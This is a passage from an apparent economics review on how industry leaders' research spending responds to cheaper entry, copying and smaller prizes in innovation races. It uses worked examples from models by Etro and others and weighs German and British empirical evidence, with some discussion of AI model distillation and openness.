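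Etro was more cautious in 2004, when he wrote that a proper comparison would require a model of the whole economy. He built one in which each innovation starts a new race. In his simulation, the economy grows by 3.3 per cent a year with leaders and 5.7 per cent without them, while the best rate would be 2.6 per cent. Faster innovation can therefore be worse, because it takes resources away from other uses. The pace changes in this model because the prize and the entry cost both depend on how soon the next innovation will come. Etro advises skepticism about the numbers, which is warranted because the interest rates he reports do not fit his own equation for growth.

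The welfare claim also assumes that the race does not harm people outside it. Anderson and colleagues give pollution as an example where such reasoning fails. Two groups of firms may achieve the same total but pollute by different amounts, so it matters which group does the work. If a leader caused more harm than the followers it displaced, the discovery would come no sooner and outsiders would be worse off. In the race example, additional harm worth more than 0.01 would outweigh the benefit.

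## Does cheaper entry make the leader spend still more?

Lowering the cost of joining an open race is different from opening a closed race to outsiders. The theorem that a leader outspends every follower applies to an open race at a given entry cost, so it does not show how the leader responds when that cost falls.

In the earlier example with flow costs and a prize of 10, a leader facing one follower spends 7.9 per unit of time if nobody else can enter. With four followers and entry still closed, it spends 19.2. If anyone can enter at a cost of 1, it spends 25. Most of the increase from 7.9 to 25 comes from having more rivals, and the rest occurs because holding back no longer slows the race. If the entry cost falls to 0.5, the leader still spends 25.

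Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a closed race and varies the number of AI labs instead of the entry cost. The paper finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the total danger does not depend on their number, but that each may do less research if every lab brings its own fixed danger.

The effect of a lower entry cost depends on when firms pay for their research and on whether any followers enter. Unless stated otherwise, the comparisons below hold the prize fixed, ignore discounting and allow a fractional number of firms. Except where noted, the figures are calculated from the published equations and do not appear in the papers.

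### When firms pay throughout the race

In the earlier race with flow costs and a square-root arrival rate, each follower chooses an arrival rate of (V − F)/2, and its place in the race is worth F. Together these two conditions determine the overall pace:

p = (V² − F²) / (4F).

Cheaper entry does not change the leader's budget, because the leader's condition, h′(z)V = 1, does not contain the entry cost. With a prize of 10, halving the entry cost from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the pace, from 24.75 to about 49.9.

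| | Entry cost 1 | Entry cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | 24.75 | 49.9 |
| Leader's spending per unit of time | 25 | 25 |
| Each follower's spending per unit of time | 20.25 | 22.6 |
| Number of followers | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| Leader's expected profit | 0.0101 | 0.0013 |

If the race is twice as fast, the leader's chance of winning halves, but so does the time for which it pays its researchers. Expected winnings and expected costs fall in the same proportion, so the leader's best budget does not change. A follower does speed up, because its place in the race is now worth 0.5 instead of 1 and it has less to lose when the race ends.

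Etro proved in 2004 that this pattern holds for any arrival rate with diminishing returns. As entry gets cheaper, followers spend more, the expected wait for the discovery shortens, and the leader's spending doesn't change. In general, the number of followers can rise or fall, because each one also spends more. In the example, it roughly doubles.

The leader therefore outspends each follower by less as entry gets cheaper. Its margin falls from 23 per cent to 11 per cent, and disappears as the entry cost approaches zero. The leader's expected research spending over the whole race also falls, from 1.01 to 0.50, because the race lasts half as long.

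Leadership also becomes less valuable, as the leader's expected profit falls to an eighth of its earlier level. The leader would now do better to stay out if its own entry cost were more than 0.25% above its followers'. A leader with an existing product also loses some of that product's value. If the product earns profits of 20 per unit of time, the value of those profits falls from 0.81 to 0.40 because the discovery that ends them comes sooner.

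The leader's budget stays exactly constant as the entry cost changes only if we allow fractions of a firm. With whole firms and an entry cost of 1, four followers enter and the leader spends 19.2. If the entry cost falls to 0.5, nine followers enter, the leader spends 22.3, and each follower spends 22.4. The leader spends about a sixth more, but only because it faces more rivals. As the entry cost falls towards zero, the leader's budget settles close to 25.

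### When firms pay at the start

If firms pay for their research up front, on top of the entry cost, as in Etro's 2007 patent race, cheaper entry makes the leader spend less. Without discounting, the leader's best budget satisfies

h′(z)V / p = 1.

Each extra unit of arrival rate adds V/p to the leader's expected winnings. When the race speeds up, that unit adds less, but the laboratory that produces it costs the same, so the leader builds a smaller laboratory.

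With the square-root arrival rate, a follower's investment z solves

(z + F)(V − z − F) = 2zV,

and the leader invests (z + F)² / (4z). Suppose the prize is 100 and the entry cost falls from 12 to 5.5.

| | Entry cost 12 | Entry cost 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Leader's investment | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Each follower's investment | 8 | 4.5 |
| Number of followers | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 25% | 11% |
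| Leader's expected profit | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The leader cuts its investment by more than half, but the race still speeds up by half. The leader continues to outspend every follower, so we can't tell from a leader's higher spending whether cheaper entry has made it spend more. When research has diminishing returns, Etro's general conditions imply that the leader always cuts its investment as entry gets cheaper.

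The leader's expected total spending falls under both kinds of cost. With flow costs, its yearly budget stays the same but the race is shorter, and with up-front costs, it invests less at the start. A programme that pays for both laboratories and researchers' wages would presumably fall between these cases.

Leaders in ordinary product markets can respond in the same way. In one of Etro's examples, firms compete on quantity and their unit costs rise with output. If the entry cost falls by three quarters, the leader and each follower halve their output, but so many more firms enter that total output rises. But Etro's general proposition also allows for markets in which a leader that lets followers in becomes more aggressive as entry gets cheaper. This does not happen in the two research races above as long as returns diminish.

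### When later races become cheaper too

Keeping the prize fixed isolates the direct effect of the entry cost, but it may be unrealistic. The winner of one race often has to defend its position in the next. If entry is cheaper in every race, the next discovery comes sooner and today's winner earns profits for a shorter time, so the prize is smaller.

Etro's 2004 paper includes a model of a sequence of races with flow costs. In its numerical example, the current product earns 100 per unit of time and the entry cost is 0.1. The prize for winning the next race is then worth 3.4, and the leader spends 2.9. If we halve the entry cost in the same equations and let the prize adjust, the prize falls to 2.7 and the leader's spending falls to 1.8. The pace of innovation rises by about a quarter, but it would double if the prize stayed fixed.

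Even under flow costs, a leader may spend less as entry gets cheaper, because it expects any lead it wins to end sooner. This calculation compares the industry's settled states before and after entry costs fall. Etro shows that investment can rise and fall from one innovation to the next before the industry settles, so spending may differ from its eventual level for a while.

### When the leader keeps every follower out

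A leader that wants to keep all followers out has to do more as entry gets cheaper, because a smaller expected profit is then enough to attract a follower. In the earlier example of a market for identical goods, the leader keeps everyone out by producing 10 − 2√F units. If the entry cost F falls from 1 to 0.25, it has to produce 9 units instead of 8, and its profit drops from 15 to 8.75.

Etro finds that the leader in that market keeps followers out no matter how cheap entry becomes, though its margin shrinks towards zero. Research usually has diminishing returns, so as entry gets cheaper, keeping followers out eventually costs the leader more than the market is worth.

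Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft, in *Endogenous Market Structures and Innovation by Leaders*, study a contest that shows this limit. Each firm makes a single attempt rather than racing through time. It chooses an effort z, which is also its chance of success, and pays dz²/2 plus the entry cost F. It earns V if it alone succeeds. If two or more firms succeed, competition between them removes the profit. The leader commits to its effort before the others decide whether to enter.

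Suppose one follower is considering entry. If the leader's effort is L, the follower's best effort is (1 − L)V/d, which gives it an expected profit of

(1 − L)²V² / (2d) − F.

This is zero when L equals

1 − √(2dF) / V,

so that is the effort the leader needs to keep everyone out. The required effort rises as the entry cost falls.

If the leader lets followers in, each of them chooses an effort of √(2F/d), which we can call x. The leader's best effort is then the smallest solution of

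L(1 − L)² = x(1 − x).

The leader compares its profit from this choice with its profit from keeping everyone out. Suppose d is 1, the prize is 0.4, and the leader has no existing product.

| Entry cost | Leader's effort | Followers | Leader's expected profit | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.65 | None | 0.040 | 65% |
| 0.004 | 0.78 | None | 0.005 | 78% |
| 0.003 | 0.085 | About 20 | 0.00003 | 82% |

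From the first row to the second, the leader works harder because entry is cheaper. At an entry cost of 0.003, however, keeping followers out would take an effort of 0.81 and leave the leader with a loss of about 0.006, so it lets them in and reduces its effort by nine tenths. Its effort is still slightly higher than each follower's, which is 0.077. Czarnitzki and colleagues also conclude more generally that deterring entry is not worthwhile for the leader when the entry cost is small enough.

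In this example, deterrence stops being worthwhile when the entry cost is just below 0.0035. If entry costs more than about 0.029, the leader can ignore potential followers, because the effort it would choose without rivals, 0.4, is enough to keep them away. As entry gets cheaper, the leader's effort stays at 0.4 at first, climbs to about 0.79, drops abruptly to about 0.09 and then declines towards zero. Cheaper entry can therefore raise or lower the leader's effort, depending on where the entry cost starts and how far it falls.

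The same thing can happen in the race with flow costs. The leader's budget stays at 25 regardless of the entry cost only if followers still enter at that budget. With an entry cost of 4, the leader does best to keep everyone out, which takes a budget of 5.1. With an entry cost of 3, keeping them out takes 16.7. Once the entry cost falls to a little over 2, deterrence is no longer worthwhile.

Cheaper entry usually speeds up discovery in these models. In that race, though, it can slow discovery when the leader stops deterring followers, if the number of firms must be a whole number. Just before the leader gives up deterrence, it spends about 44 and the pace is 6.6. It then admits one follower and cuts its budget to 7.9, and the pace falls to 6.0. The pace rises again as entry gets even cheaper and more followers join.

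### Would followers believe that the leader will keep them out?

Deterrence works only if followers expect the leader to make the effort it has announced. Once they have stayed out, the leader in the contest would rather cut its effort to 0.4, the level it would choose with no rivals. The cut would raise its expected profit by 0.03 if the entry cost is 0.01, and by 0.07 if the entry cost is 0.004.

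When entry is cheaper, the leader must therefore spend more to deter followers, and they have less reason to believe it will. Unless the leader has already sunk the money, cheaper entry may make it spend more over a narrower range of entry costs than in the contest model.

A leader with an existing product has somewhat more reason to keep followers out, because in the contest it keeps its old profits if nobody succeeds. With an entry cost of 0.003, the chance that nobody succeeds is 19 per cent if the leader keeps followers out and 18 per cent if it lets them in. Because this difference is so small, deterrence is worthwhile only if the old profits exceed about 0.37, almost as much as the prize.

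### When innovation itself closes the market

Cheap entry looks better in another group of models. In *Entry and Productivity Growth* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2004), each incumbent faces a possible foreign entrant that uses the best technology available. Lower entry costs make the entrant more likely to appear. The entrant can see whether the incumbent has innovated before deciding whether to enter.

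An incumbent that starts one step behind the newest technology can catch up by innovating. A potential entrant then stays out, because competition between two equally good firms would leave neither with a profit. An incumbent that starts two steps behind is still behind after innovating, so it loses its market whenever an entrant appears.

Let e be the chance that an entrant appears, g the factor by which an innovation raises productivity, and k the size of profits relative to research costs. An incumbent close to the frontier then innovates with probability

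k(g − 1 + e),

and one further behind does so with probability

k(g − 1)(1 − e).

Suppose k is 0.4 and g is 1.25. If the chance of entry rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the advanced incumbent raises its probability of innovating from 14 to 22 per cent. The backward incumbent lowers its probability from 9 to 7 per cent, because it is less likely to keep what it gains. Aghion and colleagues also show that incumbents' average productivity growth rises with the threat of entry if research is expensive enough relative to profits.

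The assumption that innovation guarantees survival is extreme, but the argument does not need it. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* that an incumbent at the frontier only has to be more likely to survive entry than one that lags behind. The argument depends on how much innovation improves the incumbent's chance of survival.

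Czarnitzki and colleagues object that these models involve only one potential rival at a time. They argue that if outsiders could keep entering until their profits disappeared, the incumbent would lose its motive to escape entry and would do no research. This follows if the incumbent has no first-mover advantage and its research leaves room for others to join. The argument is less persuasive where a successful innovation makes the market unattractive to every outsider, as it does to the foreign entrant.

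The disagreement depends on whether the leader's effort can keep followers out. Cheaper entry makes the leader increase its effort when it is still trying to keep them out and its position justifies the cost. In the research races above, once followers will enter whatever the leader does, cheaper entry gives it no reason to increase its effort beyond the effect of the number of rivals.

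## What happens to the leader's effort when followers can copy its results?

Copying the leader's current technology lowers a follower's cost of entering the next race. But if firms expect rivals to copy the next discovery too, copying also lowers the prize, because whoever makes that discovery will earn less from it. The comparisons so far changed only the entry cost, and the smaller prize can change the leader's effort further.

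As before, the examples assume a square-root arrival rate and no discounting, and they allow fractional numbers of firms. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are calculated from the published equations.

### A smaller prize

With flow costs, the leader's condition is h′(z)V = 1, so the leader always spends less when the prize is smaller. If the prize falls from 10 to 8 and the entry cost stays at 1, the leader cuts its spending from 25 to 16, and each follower cuts its spending from 20.25 to 12.25. The overall pace drops from 24.75 to 15.75.

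Etro writes in one passage that followers respond more strongly to the prize than the leader does, and in another he writes the opposite. Both are true in a sense in this example, because the leader cuts its research more in absolute terms (9 against 8), while the followers cut theirs by a larger percentage. As a result, the leader's margin over each follower widens from 23 to 31 per cent, even though it does much less research than before.

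The effect is less certain when the number of followers is fixed. A smaller prize also makes the followers less aggressive, which can change how much the leader gains by holding back. Etro finds that the leader's spending may rise or fall. In the earlier example with one follower, it falls from 7.9 to 5.0.

With up-front costs, the leader can spend slightly more when the prize falls. Take the earlier race with an entry cost of 12.

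| | Prize 100 | Prize 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Leader's investment | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Each follower's investment | 8 | 7.3 |
| Number of followers | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Leader's expected profit | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The leader's investment rises with V/p, as before. The prize falls by 20 per cent, but the pace falls by almost 21 per cent because some followers leave, so V/p rises slightly. The pace falls by more than the prize because each remaining follower has a larger influence on the race, so it holds back more and builds a smaller, less efficient laboratory. The leader responds by investing more. Etro reports the same tendency in a version of the race with no separate entry cost, where a more valuable innovation encourages followers to invest but makes the leader invest less.

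### Cheaper entry and a smaller prize together

Suppose copying halves the entry cost and also takes a fifth off the prize. With flow costs, the results are as follows.

| | Overall pace | Leader's spending | Each follower's spending | Number of followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying (F = 1, V = 10) | 24.75 | 25 | 20.25 | 4.4 |
| Cheaper entry only (F = 0.5, V = 10) | 49.9 | 25 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
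| Smaller prize only (F = 1, V = 8) | 15.75 | 16 | 12.25 | 3.4 |
| Both (F = 0.5, V = 8) | 31.9 | 16 | 14.1 | 7.4 |

With both changes, the leader spends about a third less but still outspends every follower. The race runs almost 30 per cent faster, entirely because there are more followers.

The pace falls below its original level only if the prize drops below about 7.05, at which point the leader's budget has halved. If copying cut the entry cost by nine tenths, the prize would have to fall by more than two thirds before the race slowed, and the leader would then be spending a tenth of what it spent before.

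These thresholds depend on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Etro cites estimates in which the arrival rate rises with spending to a power between 0.1 and 0.6 (a square root is a power of 0.5). When entry costs are small, halving them leaves the pace unchanged if the prize also falls by about 24 per cent at a power of 0.6, or by about 46 per cent at a power of 0.1. The threshold is lower at 0.6 because a smaller prize slows the race more when research responds strongly to spending.

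The result is similar when firms pay their costs up front. If the entry cost falls from 12 to 5.5 and the prize falls from 100 to 80, the leader cuts its investment from 12.5 to 5.6, but the pace rises from 14.1 to 16.9. The prize would have to fall to about 67 to keep the pace at 14.1.

A leader that has been keeping every follower out is more sensitive to a fall in the prize. In the earlier contest where each firm makes a single attempt, a leader facing an entry cost of 0.004 and a prize of 0.4 makes an effort of 0.78 and barely profits from deterrence. If the prize falls by 2.5 per cent, it does better to let followers in and cut its effort to 0.10. A lower entry cost alone might have made this leader work harder, but a slightly smaller prize removes its reason to do so.

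### Copying the old product or the new one

So far the prize has been the same for everyone, and losers have received nothing. Etro showed that with a partial innovation, a leader facing free entry responds to the difference between what it would earn by winning and by losing, so it matters which product its rivals can copy.

In the earlier example, that difference is 75, because the leader earns 100 if it wins and 25 if it loses. If rivals can copy only the new product, winning is worth 80, so the difference shrinks to 55 and the leader cuts its spending by 46 per cent. If they can copy only the old product, losing is worth 5, so the difference grows to 95 and the leader raises its spending by 60 per cent. If they can copy both, the difference is 75 again and the leader spends as much as it would without copying.

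A leak of existing technology may lead the leader to work harder on a replacement if it expects to protect the replacement better. If it expects the replacement to leak too, it has much less reason to hurry. The pace of the race depends on the entry cost and on what a newcomer can earn, so it stays the same in both cases unless copying also changes one of these.

### When the winner has to share

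Losers may also profit by copying the winner. Let V be what the winner earns and S what each loser earns. With no discounting, followers then behave as if S were a partial refund of the entry cost. They keep entering until a place in the race is worth F − S more than simply waiting to lose, and a follower's spending still satisfies h′(z)(V − F) = 1. The leader's condition becomes

h′(z)(V − S) = 1.

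If the entry cost is 1, the winner earns 8 and each loser earns 0.5, the leader spends 14.1 and each follower spends 12.25. The pace is 28, compared with 24.75 when the winner earned 10 and the losers earned nothing. If a loser's earnings rose to equal the entry cost, firms would enter just to copy the winner, and the model would no longer limit their number. In practice, each loser's share would presumably shrink as more firms copied the winner.

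The leader outspends its followers here because all the firms share on the same terms. *Innovation Races with Reward Sharing* (De Bondt and Vandekerckhove, 2008) finds that the free-entry result may reverse if the leader has to share its prize but a follower can keep everything. Etro's equations indicate that this takes little sharing. A leader that expects to keep only part of the prize spends as if that part were the whole prize, while a follower spends as if the prize were V − F, the prize minus the entry cost. With a prize of 10 and an entry cost of 1, the leader spends less than a follower once it has to give up more than a tenth of its winnings. If the entry cost is 0.5, more than a twentieth is enough.

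This calculation assumes that the lost part of the prize does not go to the followers. If it does, a larger budget for the leader also makes entering as a follower more attractive, so the race speeds up and the leader has another reason to hold back.

With a fixed number of followers, the sharing rule can have the opposite effect. The leader then normally spends less than a follower. But De Bondt and Vandekerckhove find that it may spend more if it earns little from its current technology, and that it will spend more if it can fully protect its market while the followers cannot protect theirs. Such a leader has more to win, and it has less to fear from provoking its followers because it collects a share if one of them succeeds.

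The leader's results may be the easiest to copy, because everyone studies its products, or the hardest, because it has the most patents and customers. The theorem that the leader outspends every follower can be relied on only if the leader is protected from copying at least roughly as well as the followers are.

### Running far enough ahead that followers give up

*Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2020) studies industries where a leader can discourage followers by being far ahead, which it cannot do in a race without memory. A follower one step behind does research on the same terms as the leader and can overtake it with a single success. A follower two steps behind finds research so expensive that it stops, perhaps because the leader holds patents or has kept knowledge to itself. The leader is then safe until the gap shrinks to one step again, which happens at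 a rate τ as patents expire or knowledge spreads.

The leader's profits are the same whether it is one step ahead or two. Its only reason to do research is to make its followers give up, which Piazza and Zheng call an "endpoint strategy". If a is the followers' combined arrival rate when they are one step behind, r the interest rate and Π the leader's yearly profit, a second step is worth

aΠ / ((r + a)(r + τ))

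to the leader.

Suppose the leader earns 15 a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the followers' arrival rate is 0.1. A one-step lead is then worth 100. If a two-step lead lasts 20 years on average (τ = 0.05), it is worth 200, so the leader would pay up to 100 for the second step. If copying shortens the two-step lead to an average of two years, the second step is worth only about 18. Piazza (2011) presents an earlier version of the model in *Leadership contestability, monopolistic rents and growth*, and describes frequent patent expiry as neutralizing the endpoint strategy in this way.

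Copying can also strengthen this motive. If it raised the arrival rate of followers close behind the leader from 0.1 to 0.2, the second step would be worth 120 instead of 100, because the leader would be more likely to lose its position by staying where it was. But this depends on a two-step lead still lasting 20 years. If followers could also catch up by copying from two steps behind, the leader would have no safe position to reach.

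Piazza and Zheng find that research by leaders lowers long-run growth. When a leader succeeds, its industry stops innovating until the followers catch up. Suppose the leader in the example also had an arrival rate of 0.1 whenever its followers were one step behind. The industry would spend two thirds of its time with nobody doing research and would average one innovation every 15 years. If the leader did no research, the followers would average one every 10 years. Easier copying may therefore both reduce the leader's effort and speed up innovation.

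This result depends on followers overtaking the leader in a single step. The possibility of leapfrogging was also decisive in the race Fudenberg and colleagues studied. A follower that only draws level by copying threatens the leader less, unless it can then use what it copied to get ahead.

### Why a close rival may make the leader try harder

Two firms with equally good products may compete away most of their profits, so either can gain a lot by moving one step ahead. A firm that is already far ahead has less to gain, because it earns good profits without another innovation. This is the escape-competition argument, which Aghion and colleagues made prominent. It implies that the leader will do more research if copying keeps bringing followers close.

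*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) combines this argument with the discouragement of followers. In its model, two firms earn nothing when they are level, and each further step ahead adds less to the leader's profit than the one before. A follower's research becomes more expensive as it falls behind. Both firms work hardest when the gap is small. A laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) also found that players invested most, on average, when they were tied.

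Andrews then gives followers a second way to innovate, which succeeds less often but costs the same no matter how far behind they are. In numerical simulations, when this route is cheaper, a distant follower works harder, but both firms work less when they are close, which is when effort should be greatest according to the escape-competition argument. They work less because falling behind is less serious for the follower and a long lead is less valuable to the leader.

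The second route, unconventional research, differs somewhat from copying because it can take a follower past the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying in AI mainly helps followers catch up, though catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later.

A close rival should make the leader try harder only if the leader can pull ahead of it. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) illustrates this with an economic model of AI distillation. An incumbent sells access to an AI model of fixed quality at a fixed price. A competitor buys some of that model's output to train its own cheaper model, which is always of lower quality. Customers differ in how much they care about quality, and each buys the AI model that offers the better value, or neither.

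In one of the paper's examples, the incumbent's model has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.6, and the competitor's has a quality of 0.5 and a price of 0.15. If customers' concern for quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the incumbent would sell to 40 per cent of them without the competitor and earn 0.24 per potential customer. With the competitor, it sells to 10 per cent and earns 0.06, plus whatever the competitor pays for its training data.

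Sen and colleagues treat the incumbent's quality as fixed. Suppose instead that the incumbent could raise its quality from 1 to 1.1, and neither firm changed its price.

| | Gain to the incumbent per potential customer |
|---|---|
| No competitor | 0.03 |
| Competitor's quality stays at 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Competitor copies the improvement and reaches 0.6 | 0 |

The improvement is worth almost three times as much when the incumbent has a competitor to pull ahead of, even though the incumbent's total revenue is much lower. But if the competitor copies the whole improvement at once, the incumbent gains nothing. So a leader may have good reason to try to extend its lead over a close follower if it expects copying to take a year, but almost none if it expects copying to take a week.

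Sen and colleagues suggest that the incumbent could also respond by releasing a smaller, cheaper model of its own instead of doing better research. In the same illustration, it could match the competitor's quality, slightly undercut its price and take all its customers. It would earn about 0.14 per potential customer after paying the cost of the release. If the release costs almost nothing, the threat alone keeps the competitor out. Having this option reduces how much of its prize the incumbent could lose to distillation.

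### When it pays to wait and copy

If copying is cheap enough, a firm may prefer to let someone else innovate first. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two identical firms that could each launch a new product in a growing market. The first to launch pays to innovate and has the market to itself until the other pays to imitate. The product is certain to work, so each firm only decides when to act.

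Suppose innovating costs 100, the interest rate is 10 per cent and the market grows steadily at 5 per cent a year. A firm alone in the market earns a yearly profit equal to the market's size. If there are two firms, each earns 0.4 times that size.

| Cost of imitating | Market size at first launch | Behavior of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.25 | Each rushes to be first |
| 64 | 10 | Neither rushes nor delays |
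| 20 | 25 or more | Each waits for the other |

When imitating costs 100, the first firm can expect a long monopoly, so both firms hurry to launch. When it costs 20, the second firm launches immediately after the first and pays much less, so neither wants to go first. The product then arrives at least 28 years later than when imitating costs 100. The firms do best at an intermediate imitation cost of 64. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues also find that innovators rely more on patents and secrecy when imitation is cheap.

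This model gives reason to doubt the assumption in Etro's main model that losers get nothing. When imitators can do nearly as well as the innovator at a fraction of the cost, firms may not race at all. The model has only two firms and no fixed leader, so it does not directly contradict the free-entry theorem.

### When the leader gives its results away

An AI developer may also deliberately let others copy its model by releasing it openly. Several recent papers study this choice, but they explain less about how much the developer will then invest in research. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness as technical disclosure that makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt and may also help a competing model, but holds the quality of the underlying models fixed. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer gains only reputation from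 opening its model, in proportion to the model's performance.

In Jamison and Yu's economic model (*Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026), the developer of an open AI model learns from the applications other companies build on it and uses that knowledge to improve the next version. Copying then makes the next race easier for the developer as well as for its rivals, an effect that the patent races above leave out.

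Jamison and Yu use data from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that developers must expect large long-term benefits, but this assumes that developers chose the level of openness that was best for them. If some developers misjudged the benefits or opened their models for other reasons, the estimate of long-term benefits would be too high.

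Any benefits of openness may not apply to a leader whose results leak or whose rivals distill its models. In Jamison and Yu's analysis, developers choose how open to be and learn from the people who build on their work. A rival that secretly trains on a leader's outputs has little reason to share what it learns. In earlier research that Jamison and Yu discuss, rivals also gain knowledge from open models, which may reduce investment. Jamison and Yu also cite evidence that developers have less incentive to release a model openly as its quality approaches the frontier, which suggests that the leader is the firm least likely to permit copying.

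## Do leaders in real industries respond to entry as the theory says?

There is some evidence that leaders threatened by entry do more research than their followers, but less evidence that the threat makes leaders do more than they otherwise would. Several of the best-known studies cover industries where a few firms knew exactly who their rivals were, so the studies reveal little about free entry.

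### German firms that feared new competitors

Czarnitzki and colleagues describe their study of German manufacturing as a first attempt to test the free-entry theory. They used a 2005 survey in which 1,857 firms answered questions about competition between 2002 and 2004 and about research spending in 2004.

The survey asked each firm how strongly it agreed that new competitors posed a high threat to its market position. Czarnitzki and colleagues scored the answers from 0 (no threat) to 3 (high threat). They counted a firm as a leader if it said it was larger than its main competitors, and 149 firms did. Each firm therefore defined its own market and rivals, including foreign rivals that national market-share statistics would miss.

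They measured research as a percentage of sales. An ordinary regression handles such data badly because many firms do no research and spending cannot fall below zero. A Tobit model deals with this by assuming that each firm has an underlying inclination to do research, which may be negative. Firms with a positive inclination spend that amount, and the rest spend nothing. The model estimates how much each factor, such as the threat of entry, raises or lowers the inclination. It then predicts average spending, allowing for the chance that a firm spends nothing.

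The predictions below are for a firm with average characteristics. Three appear in the paper, and the one for leaders without a threat is calculated from its published estimates.

| | No threat of entry | High threat of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | About 0.78% of sales | 0.78% |
| Other firms | 0.81% | 0.42% |

When the threat of entry is high, leaders spend almost twice as large a share of their sales on research as other firms do. This agrees with the theory, but the difference arises because the other firms do about half as much research when they feel threatened, while leaders do about the same amount as before. The small difference between a threatened leader and a firm that faces no threat is not statistically significant.

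Each step up the four-point scale of entry threat lowers a non-leader's inclination to do research by 0.273 percentage points of sales. For leaders, an offsetting effect of 0.270 cancels nearly all of this. These estimates support the claim that leaders do not cut back as other firms do, but not the stronger claim by Czarnitzki and colleagues that entry threats increase a leader's research.

Even that result depends on a statistical choice. A simpler version of the model assumes that research is equally unpredictable in every industry and at every size of firm. In that version, threatened leaders do cut their research, though by less than half as much as other firms. A statistical test strongly favours the version used for the table.

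Measuring research as a share of sales also affects the comparison, because the theory is about amounts of money. Suppose a leader sells goods worth €100 million a year and a follower sells half as much. At the predicted rates, the leader spends about €780,000 on research with or without a threat of entry, while the follower spends €405,000 without one and €210,000 with one. The leader outspends the follower even without the threat, and the threat widens the gap.

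Neither basic model of a research race fits this pattern completely. Cheaper entry should make followers spend more if firms pay throughout the race, and make the leader spend less if firms pay at the start. But a manager's fear of new competitors doesn't necessarily mean that entry is cheap, so this evidence is not enough to choose between the models. The survey also cannot show whether the threat of entry brought innovations sooner, because it measured each firm's spending and not the overall pace of research.

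### How much weight can the German result bear?

The study compares different firms over a single period rather than following the same firms as entry became easier, so threatened firms may differ from the others in ways the survey missed. Badly run firms with ageing products, for example, might do little research and also worry about newcomers. That would produce the low figure for threatened followers even if the threat itself had no effect.

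A firm's size relative to its competitors is also only a rough proxy for moving first. A large firm may commit to its research budget early, but it may also keep up its research because it has more cash or can use each discovery across more sales. Czarnitzki and colleagues controlled for the number of employees, existing patents, and differences between industries and regions. They also checked whether firms had become leaders through earlier research. Among the roughly 1,000 firms with the necessary data, past research did not help predict which firms were leaders after controlling for past sales. This makes it less likely that research caused leadership, but it doesn't show that the leaders moved first.

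Research could also affect the perceived threat, since a firm with a strong research programme may feel safer. To test for this, Czarnitzki and colleagues used instrumental variables, factors that should change the threat of entry without directly changing a firm's research. They chose the average sales of firms in the industry, new investment per employee, and changes in the cost of materials. They found no sign that research affected the perceived threat.

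The test result is only moderately reassuring. The instruments predicted the threat of entry only about as well as a common rule of thumb requires, so the test could have missed a real problem. Czarnitzki and colleagues also ran it on the version of their model that gives leaders and other firms the same response to entry, so it does not check the difference between their responses, which is the result that matters most here.

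Few of the leaders in the sample were in fast-moving industries. Of the 149, 3 were in information and communication technology and 7 were in electronics, compared with 13 in food. The study is still the most direct evidence on how leaders respond when entry is open, but most of its leaders were in industries very unlike AI.

### Entry by firms at the technological frontier

To better separate cause from effect, Aghion and colleagues used policy reforms as instruments for entry. They followed 5,161 domestically owned manufacturing plants in Britain between 1987 and 1993, when several reforms made it easier to enter some industries than others. The European Union was removing barriers within its single market, the British government was selling state-owned companies, and the competition authorities were intervening in particular industries.

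They measured entry by the share of an industry's workers employed in new plants opened by foreign firms that had not previously operated in that industry in Britain. These firms were likely to use the most advanced technology. To measure how far each British industry was from the technological frontier, they compared its output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States.

A typical increase in foreign entry, equal to half a percentage point of an industry's employment, had very different effects depending on this distance.

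| Position of the British industry | Change in existing plants' annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Close to the frontier | +2.0 percentage points |
| Typical distance | +0.7 points |
| Far behind | −0.6 points |

These are large effects, since output per worker in the average plant was growing by only about 1 per cent a year. Productivity can also rise because a plant copies its new neighbour, so Aghion and colleagues looked at patents in a separate sample of 174 companies listed on the London stock exchange and found the same pattern. The productivity results were stronger among plants that were more likely to be industry leaders.

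This supports their argument, described earlier, that firms near the frontier innovate to survive entry while those far behind are discouraged from innovating. It also offers another explanation for the German result. If Germany's leaders were closer to the frontier than their followers, the leaders would have had more reason to keep up their research when newcomers threatened to enter, whether or not they moved first.

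The kind of entrant mattered too. New plants opened by British firms had no detectable effect on existing firms' productivity growth or patents. These plants were on average about a tenth the size of the foreign entrants' plants, and Aghion and colleagues think most of them were well behind the frontier. In their theory, an entrant one step behind the newest technology encourages firms a moderate distance from the frontier but has little effect on those already close to it. By this reasoning, a leader should worry about a follower that uses a copy of last year's technology to reach the frontier, but not much about one that can only copy.

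The British study provides evidence about easier entry, because the reforms lowered barriers and more firms came in. It is less informative about fully free entry, because the data don't show that firms kept entering until no profit remained. The study also measured each industry's distance from the frontier, but did not identify which firm in an industry committed to its research first.

### Old products and late adoption

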